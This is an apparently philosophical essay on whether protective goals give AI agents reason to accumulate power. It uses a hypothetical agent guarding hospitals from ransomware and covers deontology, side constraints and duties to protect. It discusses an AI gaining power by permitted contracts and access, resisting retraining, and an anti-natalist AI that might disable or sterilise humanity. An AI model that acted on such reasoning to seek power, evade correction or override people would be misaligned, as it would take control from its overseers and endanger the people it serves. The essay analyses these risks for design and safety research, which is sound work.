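# Protective and benevolent goals as reasons to acquire power

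## What a protective goal is and why it raises a question about power

A protective goal is a goal of preventing harms or rights violations that others commit. Bodyguards, police forces and peacekeepers all have one. A protective goal differs from a rule against doing harm oneself. A night watchman who never steals has kept the rule against theft, but he has failed at his job if he lets burglars empty the warehouse.

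The difference matters to anyone who writes instructions for an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps it chooses itself. An agent with a protective goal has to stop people who don't want to be stopped, and a more powerful agent can stop more of them. The goal therefore gives the agent a reason to gain power, even if the agent is scrupulous about how it does so.

### A guardian for hospitals

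Suppose a regional health authority assigns an AI agent to protect the region's forty hospitals from ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files so they can demand payment for the key. Hardly anyone would dispute this goal, which is why it serves as the example here.

At the start, the agent owns nothing. It can use a fixed amount of rented computing power and has a yearly budget of $2 million, but an official must approve any purchase above $10,000. It can see traffic on the hospitals' own networks and the logs of their machines, but not the contents of patient records or anything on outside firms' networks. It can warn staff, block an address at a hospital's firewall, disconnect a suspect machine from the network (except medical devices), and restore files from backup. It may also sign agreements that serve the task. Its rules forbid it to break into anyone's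 computer, deceive or threaten anyone, or spend money without authority, but they don't address how large it may become.

### Rules for oneself and aims for everyone

The agent's list of forbidden acts is structured like a deontological morality. Deontology is a family of moral theories that judge choices by something other than their results, and in its most familiar forms some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Consequentialism judges an act by its results. In a stock case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. A consequentialist must approve of the killing if nothing else is at stake, but deontologists reject it.

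A side constraint, a term used by the philosopher Nozick in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a rule that forbids an agent certain acts however much good they would do, but doesn't require it to make others obey the rule. Under such a rule, the hospital agent may not break into a computer, even one that belongs to a ransomware gang, but it isn't required to stop anyone else's break-ins. Some proposals would build such constraints into AI. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that people may not know what goals an advanced system has, so it is worth ensuring that the system would refuse to use certain means for any goal. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a deontological agent, with an article that forbids breaking a constraint even to prevent similar or worse violations by others. These rules limit how an agent pursues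 its goal, but an agent could follow all of them and still become very powerful.

Many constraints protect rights. A claim-right is a claim on someone else's conduct, so at least one other party always has a matching duty. An employee's right to wages matches the employer's duty to pay them, and a child's right against abuse matches a duty in every other person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rights are negative when they protect the holder from interference and positive when they entitle the holder to something, such as an education. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that all AI systems should respect negative human rights, as safety constraints that designers keep separate from a system's positive goals. They do not think it sensible to require every AI system to help fulfil positive rights, because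 they see the state as the natural bearer of that duty.

A protective goal does not fit neatly into this scheme. A hospital has a negative right that nobody lock its files. An agent can respect that right by leaving the files alone, which it does even when switched off. To protect the right, the agent must also stop everyone else from locking the files, a service that requires it to keep running and to have resources such as equipment.

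Philosophers distinguish agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason refers back to the agent who has it, as in the aim that *I* not break into a hospital's network. An agent-neutral reason gives everyone the same aim, such as that fewer people break into hospital networks. Thomas Nagel's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets it out, is whether the general form of the reason has to mention the person who has it. If Ann has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do just as well. If it matters that the person is Ann's friend, the reason is agent-relative. The hospital agent has both kinds of reason. On the usual reading, a side constraint gives agent-relative reasons, while a protective goal is agent-neutral in content,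 since anyone could share the aim of fewer attacks, even though the health authority has assigned the work to one agent.

An agent given constraints but no protective goal may still develop one, according to D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. It seems strange to hold that it is wrong for me to kill innocent people while denying that it is better if fewer people kill them. So an AI that takes its own rules seriously may come to care whether humans follow them too. D'Alessandro argues that if it can then reduce the number of major wrongs without committing any itself, it will aim to do so. Whether concern for one's own conduct must extend to the conduct of others is open to dispute. On the most familiar deontological views, each agent simply obeys the norms, and nobody is required to maximise obedience. This dispute doesn't affect the hospital example, because the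 agent's owners gave it a protective goal directly.

### Power, and permitted ways of getting it

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, even when others resist. The hospital agent has power over an attack if it can stop the attack even as the attackers try to get around the agent.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea more exact. Each plan open to an agent in a given situation is treated as a gamble, with a probability for each possible outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other does and at least one more. Free information never shrinks the set of gambles, because the agent can still act as it would have without the information. If the hospital agent gains free access to a supplier's logs, it can ignore them and be no worse off, and it may well find something useful. Tarsney concedes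 that real options are rarely this easy to compare, since most close some possibilities while opening others. For example, money spent on computing power cannot also be spent on backups.

Permissible power accumulation means gaining power only by acts that the agent's constraints allow, as when the hospital agent rents a second server within its budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that people have a liberty-right to do whatever they have no obligation not to do. If all obligations are negative, as they are in Nozick's starting position before any contracts or governments exist, then every act that violates nobody's claim is permitted. Negative constraints on an AI agent likewise allow whatever they don't rule out. Most lists of wrongs don't include growth as such, so the agent has many permitted ways to gain power.

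The hospital agent could grow by several permitted routes:

- **More monitoring access.** Some attackers come in through a supplier. The agent asks the firms that handle billing and laboratory results to share their network logs, and they agree, since none of them wants to be the way in. Later it makes the same request of internet providers.
- **More contracts.** Hospitals in neighbouring regions hear that the service works and ask to join. The agent signs them up for a fee. The standard contract gives it administrator rights on their machines, because it can respond faster that way.
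- **More computing power.** With the authority's approval, the fees rent more machines. The agent uses them to run more copies of itself, which watch more networks and take apart more of the attackers' code.

This need not take the agent much effort. In their survey of arguments about catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that humans might voluntarily give significant power to AI systems because the systems are useful, and they mention militaries that might hand over control of drones. A small hospital with three overworked IT staff might gladly hand over its passwords.

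### From the goal to a reason for power

With these terms in place, the problem takes five steps.

1. The agent has the goal of stopping violations by others, here ransomware attacks on forty hospitals.
2. Stopping an attack takes ability. The agent has to notice the attack in time and have some countermeasure that the attackers cannot simply undo.
3. More ability stops more attacks. If criminals make twenty attempts a year, and eight of them come through a billing firm whose network the agent cannot see, then access to that firm's logs gives it a chance at eight attacks it would otherwise have met late or missed.
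4. Many ways of gaining ability break no rule. The billing firm consents, and the agent has lied to nobody.
5. So the agent has a reason to gain power, and its constraints do not oppose it.

The argument concludes only that there is a reason to acquire power. How strong that reason is depends on facts about attackers and the downsides of acquiring power, which the argument leaves open. Step 3 can also fail. A protector with administrator rights at two hundred hospitals is an attractive target, because a thief who steals its credentials gains access to all of them. Past some point, more access may therefore mean more successful attacks. Step 4 depends on the protector's constraints, so it may not hold if an authority adds a rule against expansion.

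The argument does not depend on a bad goal or a badly behaved agent. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar observation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* about a well-known mathematical treatment of power-seeking, in which power is roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals. Seeking power in that sense is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

Side constraints alone give an agent much less reason to acquire power. Doing nothing is usually enough to obey a rule that only forbids actions, and, as Bales and colleagues note, resources and influence help less when an agent's goal is to do nothing. D'Alessandro describes an exception. Some philosophers word a constraint as a duty to *ensure* that one does not kill, which gives an agent reason to take precautions now against its own later acts, and perhaps against the people who would make it commit them.

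### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose that ten years later the hospital agent guards every hospital in the country, all of which signed up freely, and runs on a hundred times its original computing power. Is anything wrong with this?

We could take the question to be whether each of the agent's steps was permitted, and answer it by comparing those steps with the agent's constraints. That can be hard even with a full record. The agent had to talk hospital directors into those contracts, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between manipulation and honest persuasion by an extremely skilful speaker. What follows assumes that every step was permitted.

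Whether the resulting position is acceptable is a separate question. The agent can now cut any hospital in the country off from its own records, and the hospitals long ago let go of the staff who could have managed without it. If nobody can check that power, the hospitals are under domination, meaning that they are subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Nozick held a historical view of justice in property, on which a holding is just if it came about in the right way, and opposed end-state views, which look at how holdings are distributed at the end. Anyone who applies the historical view to power will say that ten years of permitted steps must lead to a permitted position, and so will deny that there is a further question. Nozick's own discussion of the state, under the heading "How to Back into a State without Really Trying", moves from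 protective associations to a dominant one.

The historical view is hard to accept without limits when the thing held is power. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that has concluded that having children is wrong. It acquires, by permissible means, a large share of the resources that civilisation runs on, then refuses to sell them at prices people can afford, so that raising a family becomes unattractive. Few people would call this outcome acceptable, and D'Alessandro observes that even many libertarians accept limits on property in some such cases, as when a monopolist takes all of a scarce vital resource. This is one reason D'Alessandro treats an AI's moral alignment and its safety as separate properties, either of which it can have without the other. An AI is morally aligned only if rules with a good claim to be called moral largely guide its behaviour, and it is safe if it does not unduly harm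 or endanger people.

How worrying the agent's position is also depends on whether its power comes at anyone's expense, which it need not. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Once people want different things and will not give way, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to block it. The hospital agent and a hospital director both want a clean network, so they may go years without conflict, until the director wants a laboratory server back online and the agent judges that it is still infected.

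The five steps establish only that power would serve the agent's goal, which leaves open whether the agent would seek such a position. Thorstad insists that an agent may not pursue something even if it would raise the agent's chances of reaching its goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also argues that the leading arguments do not show that an agent that pursues some power would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently.

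The bank example is less reassuring about permitted steps. Scruples keep people from robbing banks, but not from accepting a better-paid job, and Thorstad himself hopes for a monthly salary. If only constraints hold the hospital agent back, nothing stops it from accepting a contract that a willing hospital offers in good faith. Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power that is strong enough to outweigh what it would gain from that power. Or the agent might not look for every way to do its task better. It might watch the forty networks it was given, block what it sees there, and never consider the billing firm.

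## Choosing between preventing violations and not committing them

Someone who thinks ransomware attacks on hospitals are wrong could tell an agent to reduce the number of attacks, never to carry one out, or both. This is the first choice a designer makes. It usually changes nothing, but it matters when the agent could prevent several violations by committing one itself.

### Rights as limits and rights as targets

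Nozick held that rights are "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). A different theory could include respect for rights in its goal, so that the best outcome is the one with the fewest and least serious violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it treats violations as a total to minimise, as utilitarians treat suffering.

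Lecture notes on Nozick from Pomona College describe a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten people by executing one innocent person. If the sheriff's goal is to minimize rights violations, the execution seems justified. If rights are a side constraint, the sheriff may not execute the innocent person, even to prevent the ten deaths. Nozick's reason was that people are separate, so saving ten others does not compensate the person who loses their only life.

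Nozick left open whether a constraint would still hold when violating it would prevent a catastrophe. Many deontologists now think it would not. On the moderate view that D'Alessandro describes, reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger. It is therefore wrong to kill one person to save another, but perhaps acceptable to kill one to save a million.

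### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

If killing is so bad that nobody may do it, it seems odd to refuse to kill once when that would prevent five killings. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and usually trace it to Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). In Hurley's version (*Paradox of Deontology*, 2013), one person can injure, deceive or kill someone and thereby stop two others from doing the same to two more people. Most of us judge that the act would still be wrong. The badness of violations can't explain that judgment, since one violation is less bad than two.

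The most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative. My constraint gives me the aim of not killing anyone myself, and each of the five killers has the same aim about themselves. If I refuse to kill, I meet my aim even though they fail at theirs. This removes the contradiction, but it mostly restates the judgment it was supposed to explain. And if the five later killings would be my own, an aim of killing as few people as possible would require me to kill one now, so the defender has to add that the constraint is about what I do at this moment.

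Frances Kamm's answer is based on the victim's status. People are inviolable, Kamm argues, meaning that nobody may do certain things to them even for a greater good. This status depends on what morality permits others to do to a person, so even a murder victim still has it. If morality allowed killing one person to prevent five killings, everyone would lose some of that status, including the five. The answer also applies if the five killings would be my own, because the one person's status doesn't depend on who would kill the five. Shelly Kagan objected that a morality permitting the one killing would make people more "saveable", which also looks like a kind of importance. I don't know of a neutral way to rank the two, so Kamm's argument will mainly persuade those who already think inviolability matters more.

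Both answers explain why an agent should not commit the one violation, but leave open whether it should care about the other five. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, points out that agent-relativity is compatible with having no reason to prevent other people's violations, and also with having a reason that is weaker than the reason against committing a violation now. A designer would get a different agent depending on which of these holds.

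### One case under three decision rules

The hospital agent sees that five criminals, working separately, are each about to lock a different hospital's files. All of them send their commands through a server that belongs to a dental practice. The owner knows nothing about this and isn't answering the phone. The agent could break into the server and wipe it, which would stop all five attacks but destroy the practice's files. Suppose that losing those files would be as serious as any one hospital losing its own.

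The agent is also permitted to block the server's address at the hospitals, but it can do this in time at only two of them. The other three have old equipment that takes an hour to accept a command, and the criminals will act within minutes.

| Decision rule | Does the agent break in? | Violations that occur | Does the rule give a reason to gain power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise all violations | Yes | One, by the agent | Yes, by any means that lowers the total |
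| Obey the constraint and take no interest in what others do | No | Five, by others | No |
| Obey the constraint and minimise others' violations by permitted means | No | Three, by others | Yes, by permitted means |

An agent that minimises all violations counts its own the same as anyone else's. It has a reason to gain power, and it may steal that power if doing so reduces the total number of violations. For example, it would break into an internet provider if that let it prevent fifty attacks.

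An agent that only obeys the constraint leaves the dental server alone. By Monday morning, five hospitals are down, but the agent has kept its rule. More access would have been no use to it, because it wasn't trying to stop anything. This design is unsuitable for guarding hospitals, but it may be right for an AI that does their billing.

The agent that obeys the constraint and also tries to protect the hospitals is the only one that both refuses the forbidden act and has a reason to gain power. It saves two hospitals and loses three. On Monday it can work out that it lost them because it had no fast controls there and no authority over the dental server. So it asks the three hospitals to install newer equipment that it can control directly, and it asks the company that hosts the server for a contract that lets it suspend any customer's machine on suspicion. If they agree, it becomes much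 more powerful without breaking any rule.

A rule against committing violations can also give a protective agent more reason to acquire power. An agent willing to break into servers can wait until it needs a particular one. An agent that follows the rule needs permission beforehand, and since it can't know which server criminals will use next, it has a reason to collect permissions widely. The agent that only minimises the total number of violations is still more dangerous, because it may take access without permission.

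### How a rule about oneself could become an interest in others

A cautious designer might conclude that it is safest to give an agent constraints and nothing else. D'Alessandro argues that such an agent may not leave other people alone. His example is the anti-natalist AI mentioned earlier, which thinks having children is wrong. It could get there from moderate deontology in a few steps:

1. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures.
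2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The benefits of creating a person are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So creating a person is wrong.

The argument requires only that the good in most lives doesn't exceed the bad by a wide enough margin, not that most lives are bad. D'Alessandro grants that if the AI's rules are purely agent-relative, it presumably won't eliminate humanity to stop people from having children. It might just refuse to help, but he describes two ways it could go further.

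Suppose an AI has a duty to *ensure* that it doesn't do wrong, and it expects humans to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. If this would be an enormous wrong by the AI's own standards, it has a reason to act now to prevent itself from taking part later.

How far the AI would go depends on what "ensure" means. If it wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might kill or disable the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people alive to avoid helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> or more. Several philosophers accept this reading of deontology, on which one should violate a few rights now if that keeps one from violating more later. If the AI must also avoid wrongdoing along the way, what it would do depends on what it counts as wrong. D'Alessandro finds it conceivable that such an AI would permit itself to sterilise everyone by nonlethal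 means.

Other versions of deontology can support the same conclusion. Christine Korsgaard reads Kant as allowing normally immoral acts, such as lying to a would-be murderer, when behaving well would make one "a tool of evil". W. D. Ross held that duties can outweigh one another, so a duty not to create vast suffering might outweigh the duty not to harm people alive now.

All this assumes that the AI would see the later version as itself, or at least as its responsibility. D'Alessandro thinks this is plausible if the modification is small. Someone who learned that brain surgery would turn them into a murderous sadist would feel responsible for preventing the crimes they would go on to commit. It is less clear how an AI would regard a copy or a more obedient successor, though it might feel something like a parent's responsibility.

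**Through reasons that everyone shares.** An AI that takes its rules seriously may also want other people to follow them. How hard it tries to bring this about depends on how much weight it gives their conduct relative to its own. It could try persuasion, and it might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could then persuade or coerce the rest. In a note, D'Alessandro adds slower kinds of social pressure and buying up vital resources by permissible means. The AI can do all this without breaking its rules, so its success depends more on its power than on its scruples.

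### How much of this applies to ordinary protection

An AI that aims to stop ransomware mostly doesn't raise the prospect of extinction that an anti-natalist AI does. An anti-natalist AI objects to having children, which billions of people do, so it would have to control nearly everyone to succeed. Few people run ransomware gangs, and an agent could stop all of them while leaving everyone else alone.

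The permitted route to power applies better to the hospital agent, and may even be easier for it than for the anti-natalist AI. The hospital agent can announce its goal and directors will sign up because of it, whereas people would stop selling to the anti-natalist AI if they learned what it wanted.

The argument from future acts applies only in a narrow form. A criminal's attack is not the agent's own act, so a duty to ensure that the agent itself never breaks in gives it no reason to stop the criminal. The duty does give it a reason to keep thieves away from its own credentials, which is welcome. But if the health authority decides to retrain the agent next year so that it can hack criminals in return, the duty gives the agent a reason to resist the retraining and to gain whatever power would help it resist. A designer can reduce this risk by forbidding the agent to break in without making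 it responsible for what it might do after someone changes it.

The argument from shared reasons matters for agents that, unlike the hospital agent, have only constraints. An AI that must not deceive anyone might come to want less deception in general, and there is a lot of deception it could try to prevent. Segev gives some grounds for doubting that the concern would spread so far. It is at least doubtful that anyone has a reason to prevent a lie that does neither harm nor good, and preventing one hardly seems worth letting a third person come to harm. When a wrong does harm someone, there is plainly a reason to prevent it, but that reason comes from the harm. There would be the same reason to prevent a flood from ruining the same hospital records.

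D'Alessandro argues only that if an AI took its rules seriously, we "might expect" it to have some interest in whether humans comply with them. This isn't evidence that any existing system reasons this way. But I think it shows that a list of constraints is an incomplete specification unless it also limits what the agent does about other people's conduct.

### Respecting a rule without promoting it

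The natural reply to D'Alessandro is that people often respect a rule without trying to make others respect it. A chess player can refuse to cheat without caring whether strangers at the next table do. Segev's analysis gives this reply some support. Deontologists usually explain why an act is wrong by saying that the person did harm, intended harm, or used someone as a means. Someone who merely fails to prevent a wrong need not have done any of these.

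Chappell (2021), in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, finds it hard to take seriously a moral attitude that is concerned only with one's own wrongdoing. He imagines a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people and can be stopped only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Ard, a bystander, believes that pushing would be wrong but wants the five to live, so he shouts "Push!" to someone on the bridge. When that person tells him to do it himself, Ard says he mustn't, because that would be killing. He doesn't care that the other person would be doing wrong. Chappell thinks Ard fetishizes his own purity. A second bystander, Anders, wants nobody to push and might tackle anyone who tried. Chappell rejects constraints altogether, but considers Anders more principled than Ard.

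D'Alessandro quotes Chappell to support the idea that it's better if fewer people kill. But Anders isn't trying to keep the number of violations down. Suppose a volunteer hacker is about to wipe the dental server on that Sunday night. An agent like Anders would stop the hacker, even though three hospitals would then lose their files. An agent that minimises others' violations would let the hacker go ahead. It would also have a reason to tip the hacker off beforehand, much as Ard shouted from beside the tracks. So an agent built to obey its constraint and minimise others' violations also needs a rule against inviting or helping others to do what it may not do itself.

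Chappell goes on to argue that Anders's position defeats itself. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) begins with five people who are each about to commit a murder, and a protagonist who could prevent all five by killing a sixth person. Anyone who wants constraints respected must prefer the five murders to the one killing that prevents them. Now suppose that the protagonist kills the sixth person and the plan fails, so that six people die. That is vastly worse than if it had worked, because five more people are dead for nothing. But it is no worse than six ordinary murders, since the protagonist at least meant well. With ">" for "preferable to" and "≫" for "vastly preferable to", the ranking is:

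Five murders > one killing that prevents five ≫ a failed attempt with six dead ≥ six murders.

The two ends of this ranking differ by a single murder, so no step between them can be larger than that, yet one of them has to be much larger. *Preference and Prevention* (2022) concludes that we should give up constraints.

A deontologist can avoid this problem by denying the first preference. We may hope that the one killing happens and still hold that the protagonist must not do it. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, he objects that quiet deontologists should want other people to do whatever leads to a better future, and should keep out of their way. He thinks principled deontologists should reject the quiet view, but acknowledges that most ethicists seem to disagree. A commenter on the post about Ard suggested that a deontologist in such a case could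 be appalled at the five murderers without holding anything against the person who rightly refused to kill. Chappell agreed that a deontologist could respond this way.

The objection has less force against a designer than against a moral theorist. A theorist who says that killing is terrible has to explain why other people's killings don't matter, but a designer can forbid an AI to break into computers simply because nobody can yet trust its judgment about when a break-in is justified. That reason applies to the AI itself and implies nothing about what it should do to others. The hard part is getting the AI to hold the rule for that reason. If it comes to see break-ins as a moral outrage, D'Alessandro's argument applies again.

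### Absolute rules when the agent isn't sure

In the cases so far, the agent knew which acts would break its constraint, but in practice it often has to guess. It may be nearly certain, for example, that a machine it is about to scan for infection belongs to a hospital, but if the machine belongs to an outside firm, the scan would be a break-in. D'Alessandro notes that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI forbidden to take any such risk can do almost nothing. A fixed limit on risk is better, but it doesn't help the agent choose when every option is over the limit and one is far worse than the others.

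Barrington's *Absolutist AI* proposes a way to keep the rule absolute and still let the agent act. The agent scores each act twice, once for the violations of duty it expects to commit and once for the good it expects to do. It rounds the violation score, which then always takes priority over the score for good. Suppose one break-in counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A scan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a break-in scores 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the agent may go ahead if the scan is useful. If the chance is 1 in 5, the scan scores 0.2, and the agent must choose an alternative that rounds to zero if there is one, no matter how many hospitals are at stake.

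Because the agent rounds the expected violation rather than the probability, a small chance of a very large violation still counts. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking into a thousand computers is an expected violation of 1. If every option carries a serious risk, the agent can ignore trivial differences in expected violation and pick the option that does the most good.

Small risks accumulate, though. An agent that runs a thousand such scans would commit one break-in on average, and if the risks are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of committing at least one. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance, which would happen quickly if the agent kept taking on hospitals.

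The proposal has a stranger consequence, which Barrington accepts. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing will kill her, but not firing will let many other people die. If an empty chamber is in place, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he may not kill, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. Yet if he doesn't know, the one per cent risk of killing her rounds to zero and he should fire. So even an absolute rule lets the agent risk a forbidden result if the probability is low enough.

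Barrington also sketches how to train such a system. One part, the maximiser, proposes whatever would achieve the most, and another, the vetoer, blocks any proposal that carries too great a risk of violating a duty. If the goal is fewer ransomware attacks, this system is close to the agent that obeys its constraint and protects by permitted means. A vetoer trained to recognise break-ins would have blocked the wiping of the dental server. It would not block the contract with the hosting company or the addition of the four-thousandth hospital.

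## Deciding how much protection is owed

On the night of the five attacks, the hospital agent saved two hospitals and lost three. The health authority might say that the agent did all it owed, since it used every control it had. A director at one of the three might answer that the agent had failed them months earlier, when it didn't ask them to replace their old equipment. If the director is right, the agent had a duty to become more powerful, not just a reason to.

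A positive duty is a duty to help another person, as opposed to a duty not to harm them. Lichtenberg observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes duties not to harm. People disagree about whether they have duties to give aid, and those who think they do also disagree about how far those duties go.

### Whether strangers owe each other protection

Alan Gewirth, a philosopher who defended a duty to rescue, imagined an excellent swimmer called Carr lying in the sun on a deserted beach. Davis is drowning nearby and shouts for help. Carr could easily swim out or throw the rope attached to his boat, but he can't be bothered, and Davis drowns. Hardly anyone would defend Carr's behaviour, but people disagree about whether he owed Davis a rescue and whether anyone may force people like him to provide one.

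Libertarians deny that a duty to help should be enforced. Narveson, writing about aid to distant poor people, holds that basic human rights are negative, so the only duties others may enforce with threats of punishment are duties to avoid inflicting evils. Narveson sees little prospect that everyone would agree to an enforceable duty to help. Common law long had a similar general rule that nobody has to help a person in distress. *Duty to Rescue*, a law review article, cites a 1980 American ruling on this rule, in which the judges suggested that courts had been eroding it with exceptions based on relationships.

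A libertarian can still approve of the hospital agent, because on that view people may sell or promise protection. The agent would then owe its forty hospitals whatever the authority had promised them, and would owe nothing to any other hospital.

Ross took a middle position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought duties can outweigh one another, and he included among them beneficence, the duty to improve other people's condition, so Carr did owe Davis something. But Ross thought the duty not to injure people was more stringent, and he counted keeping promises as a separate duty. He offered no formula for combining these duties and left each case to judgment. On this view, the hospital agent should be most careful not to hurt patients by disconnecting the wrong machine. It owes the forty hospitals the service they were promised, and it has a weaker duty to the forty-first, perhaps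 to pass on a warning.

Others think duties to help can be as enforceable as duties not to harm. The philosopher Thomas Pogge based rich countries' duties towards the global poor on the harm those countries do. Gilabert (2005), in *The duty to eradicate global poverty*, replies that causing someone's poverty is enough to create a duty of justice to assist them, but isn't necessary. He holds that some duties to help are enforceable even when the helper did nothing wrong.

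This disagreement affects how much power a protector may claim, because the theory that grants victims the most protection also gives a protector the strongest claims on bystanders. If a billing firm has no enforceable duty to help keep hospitals safe, the agent can only ask for its logs, but if the firm has that duty, somebody may be entitled to make it hand them over.

### How one right comes to need many duties

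The contrast between negative and positive rights suggests that a right to be left alone costs nothing to honour. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that no right works like this. A right is basic, in Shue's sense, if people can't enjoy any other right without it, and his main examples are physical security and subsistence. To have such a right is to have a justified demand that society guarantee it against standard threats. A guarantee takes three kinds of duty:

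- a duty not to deprive people of what they have a right to;
- a duty to protect them from others who would deprive them;
- a duty to aid those who have been deprived anyway.

Human rights lawyers now usually speak of duties to respect, protect and fulfil. *Legal Duties*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, applies these duties to civil and political rights as much as to economic ones. In the hospital case, everyone has a duty not to lock the files, somebody has a duty to stop the people who try, and somebody has a duty to restore the files when an attack succeeds.

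Shue's duty to protect includes both enforcing the duty not to deprive and designing institutions that don't create strong incentives to violate it. The second part may need much less power over other people. For example, if every hospital keeps tested backups that criminals can't reach, criminals have less to gain from locking the original files. An agent could do a lot of its protecting this way without watching anyone else's network.

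A single right can create more than three duties. Waldron's *Rights and Human Rights* uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, under which a right exists when one person's interest is important enough to justify holding others to a duty. The right not to be tortured gives everyone a duty not to torture. It also gives some people a duty to investigate allegations and bring torturers to justice, and others a duty to train police so that torture becomes less likely. Waldron calls these "waves of duties".

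For the hospitals, the waves of duty might begin with not attacking them and extend to blocking attacks, tracing the attackers, training staff, and changing the software market so that fewer flaws reach hospitals. Each step is a sensible response to the same interest, and each requires abilities that the previous one didn't. An agent that treats every wave as its own responsibility will find that it owes a great deal and can't yet do most of it.

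But even if somebody has a duty, it may not be the agent's. Waldron, following Raz, points out that we can know a right exists before we know who has the duties. The right gives us a reason to find out who is in a position to act and to work out who normally should. Preda (2024) makes the related objection that many arguments in Raz's style establish only that an interest is very weighty, and not why other people are under a duty. Raz himself called this a "common lacuna" in discussions of human rights. Patients' interest in working hospitals is about as weighty as any, but that alone doesn't show that this agent, with its $2 million budget, must guarantee them.

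Woodward (2002) raises a more serious problem in *Shue on Basic Rights*. He argues that Shue's theory entails a duty to establish a world government, since only that could guarantee everyone's basic rights. But a world government would need coercive power, and its existence would undermine other rights that the theory supports, so nobody could guarantee all of these rights together. A defender of Shue could reply that the theory requires a guarantee only against standard threats, not every threat, and that many institutions could share the work. This reply helps only if those who assign the duty limit it to standard threats, because a more complete guarantee requires a guarantor more able to overpower everyone else.

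### Limits that work for people and may not work for programs

Most accounts excuse a rescuer when helping would require too great a sacrifice. Carr ought to throw the rope, but he wouldn't have to swim into a current likely to drown him. People disagree about how much sacrifice a duty can require. *Humanitarian Intervention as a Duty* considers the objection that stopping atrocities abroad demands more of the people who intervene than any duty reasonably can, and argues that the objection doesn't defeat the duty.

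The human rule "help unless the burden on you is too great" would give a program an almost unlimited duty to help. The hospital agent doesn't get tired and can't drown, and if it has no life of its own to lead, protecting a thousand more hospitals is no burden to it. The burden falls on other people, such as the patients who wait while a laboratory server is offline, so the agent's rule has to count burdens on everyone else.

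The distinction between doing harm and allowing it also limits what a protector owes. Suppose that disconnecting a pharmacy server is certain to delay medicine for ten patients, while leaving it connected carries an even chance of an attack that delays medicine for thirty, or fifteen on average. An agent that counts all delays equally disconnects the server. If the agent gives double weight to delays it causes, disconnecting counts as twenty delays against fifteen, so it leaves the server connected and warns the staff. Philosophers dispute whether the distinction deserves any weight, and it gets harder to draw as a protector gains control. When the agent runs a hospital's firewall, its failure to close a gap starts to look like doing harm rather than allowing it.

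Special roles give some people a stronger duty to protect others but also limit its scope. On-duty lifeguards, unlike most people, have a legal duty to rescue, and courts judge them by how a reasonable lifeguard would have acted, according to the legal website FindLaw. A lifeguard driving home past a lake is closer to Carr's position. The hospital agent's role is also limited, covering only forty hospitals and one kind of crime.

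How much protection an agent owes may also depend on what others should be doing. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues that my duty to help is the same whether I'm the only person who can help or one of millions. Philip Pettit disagreed. He thought someone who is one of millions needs to do only a fair share, and if a child dies because the others did nothing, the others are responsible. Suppose criminals have twice broken into the hospitals' networks through a supplier that refuses to fix a known flaw. On Pettit's view, the agent owes the hospitals a warning and a block on the supplier's connection, but it doesn't have to take over the supplier's security just because the supplier neglects it. Singer would reject this restraint because the hospitals may suffer for it.

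Singer's principle is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Applied once, the principle requires Carr to throw the rope. But there is always another person to save, so it seems to require people to keep giving until they have little left. This is the demandingness objection, and Lichtenberg describes the worry behind it as a fear that duties to aid will take over our lives.

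Singer replies that morality really is that demanding. Thomas Nagel tried to make room for ordinary life by arguing that people's own projects give them agent-relative reasons, which sometimes outweigh the general good. Shelly Kagan objected that Nagel's account shows that such reasons exist but doesn't explain them. The account also seems to make it irrational to give up one's projects for others, which people plainly may do.

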